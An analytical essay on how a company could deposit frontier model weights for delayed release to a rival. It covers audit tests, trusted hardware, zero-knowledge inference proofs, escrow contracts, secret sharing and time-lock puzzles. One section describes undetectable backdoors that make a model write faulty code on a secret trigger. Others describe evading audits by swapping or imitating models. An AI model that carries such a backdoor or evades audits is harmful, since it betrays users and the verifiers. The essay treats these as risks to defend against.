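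The custodian therefore has to look like an ordinary customer. Zhu and colleagues ask the service each question only once, in everyday language, and collect many answers to the same question, typically 100, from a local copy of the model. They then rank the service's answer among the local ones by how unexpected its words are to the local model. If the two models are the same, the ranks over many questions should spread evenly from lowest to highest. In their trials, this test caught swaps more often than Gao and colleagues' test did with the same number of requests to the service. In *API-TAIL*'s trials, which allowed for a range of honest settings, neither test could detect a provider that replaced a tenth of its answers when limited to 200 requests.

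B could take part by buying access to M1 through ordinary accounts in month 0 and saving a few thousand answers. When it received the weights in month 18, it could compare the model's answers with the saved ones without trusting A or the custodian. If they didn't match, it would be too late to get the real M1 from the deposit, but B would have evidence for claiming a forfeit.

The check can be much stricter if A cooperates. The random choices in a model's answer come from a starting number called a seed. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the output is nearly fixed when both sides use the same seed, so an inspector can check individual answers instead of comparing distributions. A could agree to disclose the seeds for a random sample of requests. Outputs can still differ slightly because different chips and software round numbers differently, which is another reason to deposit the exact inference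 code.

A could still train a weaker model to imitate M1. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which a weaker model passed a fingerprint audit after suitable training. Such an imitation would probably do worse than M1 on very hard tasks, so the custodian should include some in the comparison and also grade the answers.

### Testing inside trusted hardware

All of these tests require someone to hold the decrypted weights. A trusted execution environment avoids this by running the model in a sealed part of the computer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version in which the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed measurement of the software it loaded, and an outsider can trace the signature back to the manufacturer.

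The inspector and A could agree on a small test program that hashes the weights, runs the model on the test questions, and reports the hash and the score. The attestation would show that this program ran unaltered. The inspector would learn how the file with the published hash scored, without seeing the weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) built a similar prototype, which also keeps the test questions secret from the model's owner. It ran a quantized model on ordinary processors and was slow.

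Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), NVIDIA's version slows an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7 percent and a 70-billion-parameter model hardly at all. Size was a more serious problem because a frontier model needs many chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still treated the lack of multi-chip support as the main limitation. The Blackwell system also encrypts the links between chips, so an inspector can now test a model that spans several of them.

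A could also run its public service in this way and attach to each session an attestation that includes the hash of the weights. Anyone could then verify that the service was using the deposited weights, without a statistical comparison.

B has to trust the chip's manufacturer, though, and if the manufacturer's home government is A's, B may reasonably suspect that someone can forge a signature. *Attestable Audits* suggests repeating the test on hardware from different vendors and letting each side choose which attestation to believe. This makes forgery harder, but it also makes theft easier because a flaw in any one of the systems could leak the weights.

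### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof could do the same job without a trusted chip. It is a file that lets anyone check that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. For a deposit, the statement would be that the weights with a published fingerprint produced a given answer to a given prompt. The fingerprint is called a commitment because A cannot later change the weights without detection.

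*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The prover rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, where each entry in the result is a long sum. To check a sum with 2ⁿ terms, the verifier sends *n* random challenges one at a time, and each round halves the number of terms left to check. A billion terms take about 30 rounds, and a prover that lied about the total would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table. In practice, a hash function generates the challenges in place of the verifier, so A can make the proof alone and publish it.

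Until recently this was too slow for large models. zkLLM needed close to 15 minutes for one pass over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) with a 13-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic and academic partners released in November 2026 and tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that one H100 chip proved about 110 tokens per second, whereas the only earlier proof of the same model had taken 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. The proof for each 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes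 39 minutes once per model and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model, so it would be impractical for A to prove every answer it sells. But A could easily handle an audit, since proving 250 full-length requests at FlashProve's speed would take about 40 minutes on one H100. B could pick requests at random from those A had already answered for customers, and A would have to prove that the committed model gave those answers.

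*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, describes several limits of such an audit. By default, FlashProve proves only one token per request, the most likely next one. An optional mode covers a whole stored reply but applies a looser standard, and neither mode checks the random sampling that most services use. FlashProve also converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and proves that version instead of the original. On two sets of text, the two versions preferred different next tokens 6.8 and 9.4 percent of the time. Unless A serves the converted version to the public, a proof about it is evidence about a close copy of the public model.

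Sable does check sampling and whole replies. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights, so keeping a model secret would require FlashProve or a similar system.

These systems show which model answered, and a related kind of proof can show how well that model performs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets the owner commit to a model once and then prove how well it does on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations that zkLLMPoT covers took an estimated 131 seconds per 512-token test. The estimate is a sum of separate operations timed on synthetic data, so a complete system might be slower.

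None of these proofs shows that the committed weights are in the deposit. A could commit to the real M1, prove that a thousand answers came from it, and deposit random noise. B would discover the mismatch only in month 18, and would then have strong evidence of fraud but still not have the model. The deposit therefore has to be opened early and checked against the commitment, and the best way to do this is probably with a sealed program in trusted hardware.

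### Hidden backdoors

A could deposit a model that passes all of these checks and still contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. M1 might work perfectly for B until a prompt contained a certain phrase, and then write faulty code. Ordinary prompts wouldn't include the phrase, so comparing answers wouldn't reveal the backdoor, and a hash or a proof would certify the backdoored model.

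*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a hidden backdoor can be very hard to rule out. Its first construction works for any model and uses a digital signature as the trigger. Only someone with the secret key can produce an input that sets off the backdoor, and a tester who can only query the model has no practical way to find one. B will eventually be able to inspect the weights, and the paper's result for that case is narrower. With certain simple training methods, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data, under standard assumptions in cryptography. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models whose inner workings the attacker has scrambled.

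These mathematical constructions mean that B can't demand a test that would certify M1 as clean, although they don't show that a company could hide such a backdoor in a frontier model trained in the usual way. B's best protection may be to insist that the deposit is identical to the model A's own customers use. A would then have to plant the same backdoor in the model its own banks and ministries use, and risk someone stealing the key.

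### Models that A never declares

Even a perfect check of M1 cannot show whether A has a better model on another server. If A's company kept its strongest model for internal use, B could fall further behind than the agreement was meant to allow, although every deposit was complete and genuine. A could also sell a new model to a few chosen customers and call it a trial.

The agreement could count internal use above some scale as deployment. To enforce that, inspectors would have to check what A's chips are doing. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development, and Constantin reports that regulators could use them to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. In the bargain between A and B, A would register a commitment for every model it ran, and inspectors would demand proofs for a random sample of the work on each cluster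 they knew about. A could still run M3 on chips that it had never reported.

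## Placing the weights with outside custodians

Once a genuine copy of M1 has left the company's servers, a custodian has to hold it until month 18. A needs the custodian not to release the weights early, and B needs it to release them on time. Software companies have used such custodians for decades, so their contracts are the natural place to start.

### How software escrow works

A company that licenses a program usually receives only the version that computers can run. It would need the source code, the readable version that programmers write, to repair or change the program, but the developer normally keeps that secret. This becomes a problem if the developer goes out of business. CNN Money's *Keeping your source code safe* (2006) describes a retailer, Trans World, whose shop kiosks ran on software from a small start-up called Fullplay. Trans World had asked Fullplay to leave its source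 code with an escrow agent, a neutral firm that stores it. When Fullplay later filed for bankruptcy, Trans World got the code and kept its kiosks running.

The usual procedure, which Baldia sets out in *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, a guide for lawyers, has six steps.

1. The developer, the customer and the agent sign a three-party contract. It lists what the developer must deposit, which should be everything a reasonably technical person needs to run, maintain and modify the program.
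2. The developer delivers the material. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the standard contracts of NCC, a large British agent, allow 30 days for this. Customers usually also demand fresh deposits, for example with each new version.
3. The agent or another tester verifies the deposit. The check may be as simple as an inventory and a virus scan, or as thorough as building the whole program from the deposited files.
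4. A release condition occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy or its failure to support the program, and the customer asks the agent in writing for the deposit.
5. The agent tells the developer, usually within five business days. The developer then usually has 30 days to send "contrary instructions", a statement that the condition has not occurred or that the developer has put things right.
6. If the developer sends nothing, the agent releases the deposit. If it objects, the agent keeps the deposit until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

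In the running example, A's company is the developer and B is the customer, so the fifth step would let A stop the release of M1 with a letter. One Iron Mountain contract, in Law Insider's *Common use of Contrary Instructions Clause in Contracts*, requires only a signed statement on the developer's letterhead within ten business days. The agent doesn't investigate whether the statement is true. In Escode's *IDG research*, an interview about escrow releases, a lawyer who worked with Iron Mountain explains that the agent generally waits for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge.

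Ordinary escrow needs a right to object because the customer and the developer may disagree about whether the developer has failed, but a calendar date leaves much less to dispute. If the contract fixes the date in month 0, it can require the custodian to release M1 on that day without waiting for a request from B or asking A. The release could then be postponed only under a stop clause.

### Other gaps in an ordinary escrow contract

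Baldia reports that agents can also usually end the contract for any reason on 60 days' notice, or if fees go unpaid, usually for 30 days. The deposit then goes back to the developer unless it has already been released. If A were paying the fees, it could recover the deposited copy of M1 by not paying them. A contract for a delayed release should instead send the deposit to a successor custodian, and B should pay the fees in advance.

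Custodians are sometimes sold or fail. NCC Group bought Iron Mountain's escrow business in 2021, and in 2024 its escrow brand, Escode, took over the customers of World Escrow, which had become insolvent. A series of releases over many years would probably outlast some of the firms holding the deposits.

The law can also override what the parties agreed. Raymond's *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* gives an example from American bankruptcy law. In 1985, a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology licence it had granted, which left its customer with only a claim for money. Lawyers warned that a bankruptcy filing could also freeze a deposit in escrow, and that a clause making bankruptcy the release condition was invalid. Congress gave licence holders some protection in 1988, but only for rights that existed before the bankruptcy. Pillion's *Contract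 Corner* therefore advises customers to have the developer grant the licence immediately, to take effect on release, instead of promising to grant it later. A's company could likewise grant B its rights to M1 in month 0, although B couldn't use them until month 18. This would help in a bankruptcy, but A could still pass a new law that overrides the agreement.

Many deposits are also incomplete. According to Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009), 66 percent of deposits lacked something and 92 percent needed further input from programmers. Iron Mountain sold verification, so it had a reason to publish high figures, but the problem is plausible because developers can easily forget a build instruction or an outside tool. Customers often solve it by hiring the original programmers. Escode's *7 Myths about Software Escrow Debunked*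 (2021) reports that more than half of the companies asked about recent escrow releases had hired programmers from the defunct developer. B couldn't count on hiring engineers from A's company, so the custodian's test run of M1 should use only the deposited files.

### How often releases happen

Nobody appears to have published an independent count of escrow releases. Escode puts disputed releases that went to arbitration over two decades at 0.688 percent, but doesn't say whether this is a share of releases, of requests or of all its contracts. Pinsent Masons reported that NCC said its releases rose 150 percent from 2008 to 2009 and blamed the recession, but the percentage doesn't show how many releases there were. In *Source Code Escrow*, Mezrich (2001) gave the rarity of releases as one reason to doubt that customers need escrow.

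Even a reliable figure for disputes would be little help in predicting what A would do. The most common release condition is the developer's insolvency, and a failed company may have nobody left who cares enough to object. A, however, would still be rich in month 18, with good lawyers, and might think its security depended on keeping M1.

### Escrow for AI weights

Escrow agents now offer to hold AI models. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* lists model weights, training data and prompts among the things a customer can protect. At the highest level of verification, engineers try to rebuild and run the system in an isolated environment. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) also covers model weights. CodeX TechIndex's *Registrasoft*, an entry in a Stanford directory of legal technology companies, describes a Madrid firm that accepts AI models and datasets. These advertisements and directory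 entries show only that the service is for sale, not that anyone has deposited a frontier model or that an agent has released one against its owner's wishes.

These services are designed to protect a business whose AI supplier fails, raises its prices or withdraws a model, so some of their features would not suit A and B. Codekeeper, for example, updates its deposits automatically every day so that the customer can restore the current system. If A could update its deposit like this, it could replace M1 with a weakened copy in month 17. The custodian should store each new deposit alongside the old ones and never let A overwrite or delete a file.

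### Splitting a key among custodians

A single custodian could take a bribe to release M1 early or refuse to give it to B. Threshold custody reduces both risks by splitting the key to the encrypted weights among several custodians. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. To require three custodians out of five, A treats the key as a number *s*, picks two random numbers *a* and *b*, and calculates

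f(x) = s + ax + bx².

Custodian 1 receives f(1), custodian 2 receives f(2), and so on up to f(5). The key is f(0), the height of the curve at zero, which no custodian receives.

Suppose the key is 7 and the random numbers are 3 and 2. The five shares are then 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Every parabola satisfies f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), so the first three custodians can calculate 36 − 63 + 34 = 7. Any other three can recover the key with a slightly different formula. If only the first two pool their shares, they learn only that the key is 27 less than the third share, which they don't have. Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a large prime, so every possible key is equally likely until a third share arrives.

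A share is about as large as the secret it protects. Splitting a 500-gigabyte model this way would produce five files of 500 gigabytes each, but a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so it makes sense to encrypt M1 and split the key. B can then keep the encrypted file at home from month 0, and A can't cut B off by raiding a warehouse. In month 18 each custodian sends its share directly to B, which rebuilds the key, so no custodian ever has the whole key.

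A single false share would produce the wrong key. Private.Me sells a product that splits the weights themselves by another method. It attaches a code to each share so the software can detect tampering before it rebuilds the model. But A creates the shares and might hand out worthless ones from the start. Verifiable secret sharing, an extension of Shamir's method, lets each custodian check that its share lies on the same curve as the others, without revealing the key.

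### The arithmetic of five custodians

Suppose each of the five custodians has an 80 percent chance of cooperating in month 18 and a 5 percent chance of being compromised before then, independently of the others. These probabilities are invented to show how the threshold affects the two risks. With a threshold of three, the chance of release is the sum of the chances that exactly three cooperate (20.5 percent), exactly four cooperate (41.0 percent) and all five cooperate (32.8 percent), or about 94 percent.

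| Arrangement | B can rebuild the key in month 18 | Someone can rebuild it early |
|---|---|---|
| Single custodian | 80% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 23% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| All 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

Raising the threshold favours A at B's expense. In the table, only thresholds of two and three lower both risks compared with a single custodian. Adding custodians helps further. If A and B used nine custodians and required any five, the chance of release would be about 98 percent and the chance of an early leak about 0.003 percent.

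All of this assumes that the custodians' failures are independent. Suppose the five custodians answer to the same government, and the 20 percent chance of refusal is the chance that this government forbids the release. The custodians will then all cooperate or all refuse, and B's chance of getting the key falls to 80 percent. If the 5 percent is the chance that the same government seizes the shares, the chance of a leak rises to 5 percent, and five custodians are no better than one. Custodians in five countries could have a similar problem if they all kept their shares on the same brand of secure hardware and a thief found a flaw in it.

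The odds also change if A or B controls some of the custodians. If A controls one of the five and the other four are as before, the chance of release falls to 82 percent. If A controls two, it falls to 51 percent, and if A controls three, B never gets the key. If B controls one custodian, the chance of an early leak rises from 0.12 to 1.4 percent, and if B controls two, it rises to 14 percent.

A and B could start with a long list of candidates and take turns striking names until five remain. Each could remove the custodians it feared most, though neither would get its favourites. This may work better than letting A and B choose two custodians each and having them agree on the fifth. If A's two always refused and B's two always handed over their shares, the fifth would decide the outcome, and the odds would again be 80 percent and 5 percent.

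### Theft of the deposit

Depositing M1 gives thieves another place to steal it from. B is an obvious suspect, since it may already hold the encrypted file and need only the key, but it has less reason to steal as month 18 approaches. Other states and criminals have no such reason to wait. Forethought lists weaker information security as a possible drawback of developing AI through an international project, because more participants would be involved. Threshold custody limits this problem because each additional custodian holds only a share.

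A's company is probably an easier target than a custodian. To serve customers, it has to run M1 on many chips and give its engineers access to the systems that run it. A custodian needs its share only once, in month 18, and can keep it on a device with no network connection. Using custodians may therefore add little to the risk A already runs by offering M1 to the public, although a custodian with poor security could add much more.

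A thief has 18 months to collect three shares one at a time. Custodians can make this harder by refreshing their shares. They jointly create a new random curve whose height at zero is 0, and each custodian adds the curve's height at its own position to its share. In the example above, adding x + x² changes the first three shares from 12, 21 and 34 to 14, 27 and 46. The new shares still give the key, because 42 − 81 + 46 = 7. But a thief who combined the old first share with the new second and third ones would get 36 − 81 + 46 = 1 instead of 7.

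Once the custodians erase their old shares, a thief must steal three shares between one refresh and the next. If the 5 percent risk is spread evenly over the 18 months and the custodians refresh every month, the chance of an early leak drops from 0.12 percent to about 1 in 240,000. This estimate assumes that a thief who breaks in during one month has lost access by the next, so it is too optimistic if the thief is a spy on a custodian's staff.

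### Forethought's proposal to split a jointly owned model

The closest published proposal to threshold custody of frontier weights is in a January 2026 draft by Forethought, labelled work in progress, for an international project to build artificial general intelligence. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

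Splitting the weights is meant to stop the United States from seizing the model. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most matters alone, and half of the project's computing power would be on its territory. Forethought worries that the country might take over the data centres once the project had succeeded. As another safeguard, the leaders of every founding member would have switches to shut the data centres down.

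With the same invented probabilities as before, a six-of-nine rule would release the weights about 91 percent of the time and leak them in about one in 870,000 cases. But the proposal doesn't guarantee a release. Giving out the weights would be a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, and the draft sets no deadline for making it. Four founders could keep the weights locked forever by doing nothing. A and B would need custodians whose contracts require them to send their shares in month 18 without a vote.

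The choice of members would also have to change. Forethought picked countries that already share intelligence or that matter to the chip supply, and all nine are American partners. This makes sense for a project the United States must be willing to join. If A were the United States and B were China, B would fear that several founders would refuse together.

A project that runs a model jointly would also have to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controlled the machines at that moment might copy them. Nobody needs to run the deposited copy of M1 between the initial check and month 18, so its key can stay split until then.

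### The Algiers Accords

Hostile states have successfully used a custodian to hold money at least once. In November 1979, Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff captive, and the United States froze Iran's assets. Fourteen months later, 52 Americans were still captive. Iran wanted its money back before it freed them, but the United States wanted them freed first.

The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) set out an exchange through a bank in a third country, with Algeria as the intermediary. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), on 20 January 1981 the United States had Iranian assets moved to an escrow account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Neither Iran nor the United States could draw on the account. Once it held $7.955 billion in cash, gold and securities, Iran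 had to let the American hostages leave immediately. After Algeria's government certified that they had left safely, its central bank had to order the payments. The hostages flew out the same day the assets were moved.

Until Algeria issued the certificate, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice, and the assets would return to the United States. But if the United States gave notice and Algeria certified the departure within the 72 hours, the payments went ahead. This protected Iran by preventing the United States from cancelling the deal once the aircraft had taken off.

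Of the $7.955 billion, the custodian sent $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans from groups of banks and held back $1.418 billion for other bank debts and disputed sums. The rest, about $2.87 billion, went straight to Iran.

### The account that Iran stopped refilling

Claims against Iran would take years to settle, so the Accords also created the tribunal in The Hague to decide them and a security account to pay the awards. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) gives the account's history. In August 1981, the United States transferred another $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to a Dutch bank, which put $1 billion into the account and sent the rest to Iran. Iran had to top up the account to $500 million whenever the balance fell below that amount, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award.

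A treaty published on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, gave the Dutch banks running the account immunity from the courts of the participating states. A custodian of weights might want the same protection, since A's company could otherwise sue it in A's courts for obeying the contract. But immunity would also make it harder for B to sue a custodian that refused to obey the contract.

Iran refilled the account for many years. On 5 November 1992, several large awards brought the balance down to $253.6 million, and Iran did not restore it. The United States complained to the tribunal in September 1993. Iran answered that only two private claims remained, worth at most $62 million before interest, so the account already held more than enough. It also pledged to add money if an award required it.

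In December 2000, the tribunal ruled that Iran had been in breach since 1992. The text set a minimum of $500 million, and the two governments could have written a shrinking minimum if they had wanted one. But the tribunal declined to order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply with the ruling. It also refused to let the United States pay any money it owed Iran into the account until the balance recovered.

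Under the Accords, the assets already with a custodian reached the people they were meant for, but Iran stopped meeting its duty to add money when it no longer saw the need. The United States may have lost little, since Iran maintained that the account had paid every award in full. But A's promise has the same weakness, because A can stop depositing new models. A could even argue, as Iran did, that further deposits are unnecessary, because M2 already does everything B needs.

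### When the asset can be copied

Once the $7.955 billion was in London, the United States no longer had it, and would have got it back if the deal had failed. A gives up much less by depositing M1, because it keeps its own copy and goes on selling access to it. This makes a deposit easier for A to accept, but it also means that A loses nothing it was using if the custodian merely keeps the weights locked, so doing that puts no pressure on A.

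Cancelling the deal is harder with weights, because a custodian that returns a readable model may have kept a copy. Encryption partly solves this. If three of the five custodians destroy their key shares, the remaining two shares can't open any copy of the file, though A would have to believe that the three had really destroyed theirs. But A could also defeat the arrangement by bribing or threatening three custodians into destroying their shares, which would make B's encrypted file useless.

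Theft is also harder to detect and remedy than at a bank, which would see that a deposit was missing and could repay the owner. A thief can copy a key share and leave the original in place, so the custodian may not notice, and no payment would erase the thief's copy of M1.

Delay is the least reassuring part of the precedent for B. The security account earned interest, so money paid late was still worth having. But the tribunal took more than seven years to rule on the American complaint, and M1 would be obsolete after a delay that long. In an ordinary software escrow, the agent keeps the deposit while the parties argue, so A could win by prolonging the dispute. A contract for weights could instead require the custodians to release M1 on the due date and have the arbitrators decide afterwards whether B owes A anything. A would then bear the risk of a mistake, because the arbitrators could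 award it money but couldn't take the weights back.

The 1981 exchange also depended on one event that Algeria could see for itself, the departure of 52 people. If B's side of the bargain is to stay out of an AI race for 18 months, a custodian has no single event to certify. A and B could base the release on the date alone, but then B would get M1 even if it had been racing in secret. Or they could ask somebody to certify B's restraint, which would give A a new fact to dispute in month 18.

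## Locking the weights until a date

Every arrangement with custodians needs somebody to act in month 18. A time lock is meant to remove that need. B receives M1 in month 0 in a form it can't read, and becomes able to read it in month 18 even if A no longer wants that.

### Why only the key needs a lock

As with threshold custody, B can hold the encrypted files from month 0, so only the short key has to be delayed. An export ban in month 17 would come too late, because A would have nothing left to ship.

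A should encrypt the key so that only B can read it, then time-lock the result. Otherwise anyone who had copied the files could open M1 on the same day as B.

The drawback for A is that it can't take the files back or fit a better lock later. If the lock fails in month 5, B gets M1 then.

### Repeated squaring

The crudest time lock encrypts the weights with a key short enough to guess. But if one computer needed 18 months to try every possible key, 18 computers would need only one month, and a lucky guess could end the search in the first week. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) proposed a calculation that can't be split among many machines.

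A picks two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* and a starting number *a*. B squares *a*, divides by *n* and keeps the remainder. It then squares the remainder and carries on in the same way for *t* squarings, which gives

a^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by *n*. A has added the key to this number and published the sum, so B subtracts to get the key. Each squaring starts from the result of the one before, so a second computer would have nothing to do until the first had finished.

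A can prepare the lock in much less than 18 months because it knows the secret primes. If *p* = 11, *q* = 23 and *a* = 2, then *n* = 253. With *t* = 10, squaring repeatedly modulo *n* gives 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. Anyone who knows the primes can replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is 220. Here 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves 144, and 2¹⁴⁴ mod 253 is also 71. This saves no work when *t* is only 10, but the exponent stays below 220 however large *t* is. With an *n* of 2,048 bits, A needs roughly 2,100 squarings to prepare a puzzle that takes B many trillions.

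To set the delay, A multiplies the number of seconds it wants by the number of squarings the solver can do per second:

t = T × S.

Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds, so for a machine that does 15 million squarings a second, A would set *t* at about 710 trillion.

Nobody has proved that B must do every squaring. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) states this as a conjecture, called the sequential squaring assumption. Cryptographers have shown that, for a restricted class of methods, finding a shortcut would be as hard as finding the primes.

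### The 35-year puzzle

In April 1999, Rivest set a public puzzle, LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It was supposed to take another 35 years to solve, and the solution would open a time capsule. *Program to create "Time-Lock Puzzle" for LCS35 Time Capsule* (Rivest, 1999) assumed a speed of 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, rising by about 22 percent a year until 2012 and by 7.5 percent a year after that. It also assumed that the solver would start at once and buy a faster computer every year. Over 35 years, this came to just under 80 trillion squarings, the puzzle's *t*. Only about 8 percent of those squarings fell before 2013, so the estimate depended mostly on computers that didn't exist yet.

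Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019. His computation took three years and three months, according to Rivest (2019), *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*. A team using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange for one task, finished on 10 May after only two months. Neither found a shortcut. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest said that the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that each squaring took far fewer resources than he had predicted.

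The table gives the speeds implied by Rivest's program and by the solvers' times. *Time-lock encryption*, a survey of such methods, mentions the possibility of the custom chip in the last row.

| Machine | Squarings per second | Time for the whole puzzle at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 842 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2019 | 75,000 | 34 years |
| Fabrot's ordinary processor | 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
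| The second team's FPGA | 15 million | 2 months |
| A possible custom chip | 154 million | 6 days |

Rivest later said, in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, that he had come "within a factor of two", since the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35. This understates the error, because neither solver began in 1999. At the growth rates Rivest assumed, someone who started when Fabrot did, around January 2016, should have finished in about 2035. Fabrot's processor was more than ten times as fast as Rivest had forecast, and the FPGA was about 200 times as fast. Part of the error probably came from the starting figure, which assumed a program in Java, whereas Fabrot used a library written for fast arithmetic on large numbers.

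Rivest has since set a harder puzzle. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) describes a 3,072-bit *n* and 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as before. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, it should last at least 15 years. A machine as fast as the six-day chip would need about 15 years, or somewhat longer because *n* is larger.

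### An 18-month lock that opens in six

Suppose A chooses *t* so that a machine doing *S* squarings a second would take 18 months, but B builds one that does 3*S*. B then needs *t* / (3*S*) seconds, a third of that time, and opens M1 in month 6, when it is still A's newest model and M2 is six months away.

| Speed of B's machine compared with A's estimate | M1 opens after |
|---|---|
| half as fast | 36 months |
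| equal | 18 months |
| 3 times as fast | 6 months |
| 10 times as fast | 8 weeks |
| 200 times as fast | 3 days |

A should be able to forecast better than Rivest did, because it has to look ahead only 18 months and can test the best machines of the day. But the FPGA was nearly 20 times as fast as Fabrot's processor, even though both were running in the same spring. In 1996 Rivest and his colleagues assumed that the speed of consumers' hardware would be within a small constant factor of an intelligence agency's. B has a strong reason to build something faster than that assumption allows, since it holds the locked file and a frontier model could easily be worth the cost of a special chip.

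*Time-lock encryption* reports a suggestion from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, for measuring how fast the fastest solver is. Someone would publish puzzles that contain money and see how quickly people claimed it. This might work on companies, but a state could forgo the prize to keep its fastest machine secret.

A could also add a safety margin, but this would make B wait longer. If A sets *t* for a machine three times as fast as any that exists, M1 opens in month 54, so a sharer who wants to renege could do so in month 0 by setting *t* too high and claiming to be careful. Requiring A to give B the machine on which it measured *S* would help. B could then open M1 by month 18, although it might still open it earlier on a faster machine.

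B also has to keep the calculation going. The lock opens after a set number of squarings rather than on a set date, so if B starts in month 6, M1 opens in month 24. One unnoticed error would spoil every later result. Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors, suggested working modulo *c* × *n*, where *c* is a small extra prime, so that B can check the result modulo *c* at any point.

Rivest and colleagues thought time-lock puzzles were best suited to delays of less than a month, and preferred trusted agents when exact timing was essential. A puzzle would work better for a delay of about three months than for one of 18 months, because hardware changes less in that time. But if someone could solve the puzzle three times faster than expected, a three-month lock would still open after one month.

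### Using a public beacon as the clock

The same 1996 paper sketched a different kind of agent that stores nobody's secrets and publishes a new secret value at set times. People could lock messages to a value the agent had not yet published. In *tlock*, Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler built a practical version on the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations that publishes random numbers on a schedule.

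The League's members each hold a share of a signing key, and no member knows the whole key. On the network they now use for time locks, a new round begins every three seconds, and enough members sign its number to produce one joint signature. In month 0, A can lock M1's key to the round that falls in month 18, about 15.8 million rounds later. The signature on that round can then be used to decrypt M1's key.

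The mathematics uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together and multiplied by ordinary numbers. Let *s* be the League's secret key, *G* a fixed public point and *P* = *sG* the League's public key. A hash function turns the round number into another point, *H*, and the League's signature on the round will be *sH*. The scheme also needs a pairing, a function *e* that combines two points so that

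e(xG, yH) = e(G, H)^(xy).

A picks a random number *r*, publishes *rG*, and masks the key of M1 with

e(P, H)^r = e(G, H)^(rs).

B doesn't know *r* and can't calculate the mask in month 0. In month 18 the League publishes *sH*, and B calculates e(*rG*, *sH*), which also equals e(G, H)^(rs).

This lock opens within seconds of the set time, and B doesn't have to run a computer for 18 months. The League also never learns that M1 exists. A can press a custodian to hold back one key, but the League's signature for a round opens everything locked to that round, so the League couldn't withhold M1 without withholding the rest.

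#### If members collude

drand's *Timelock Encryption*, from the project behind the League's software, warns that a threshold of dishonest nodes (the members' computers) could produce every future signature at once. The current network began with 18 organisations running 22 nodes. An earlier one required 11 of 21. If A had first encrypted the key to B, the colluding members couldn't read M1 themselves, but they could sell B the signature in month 1.

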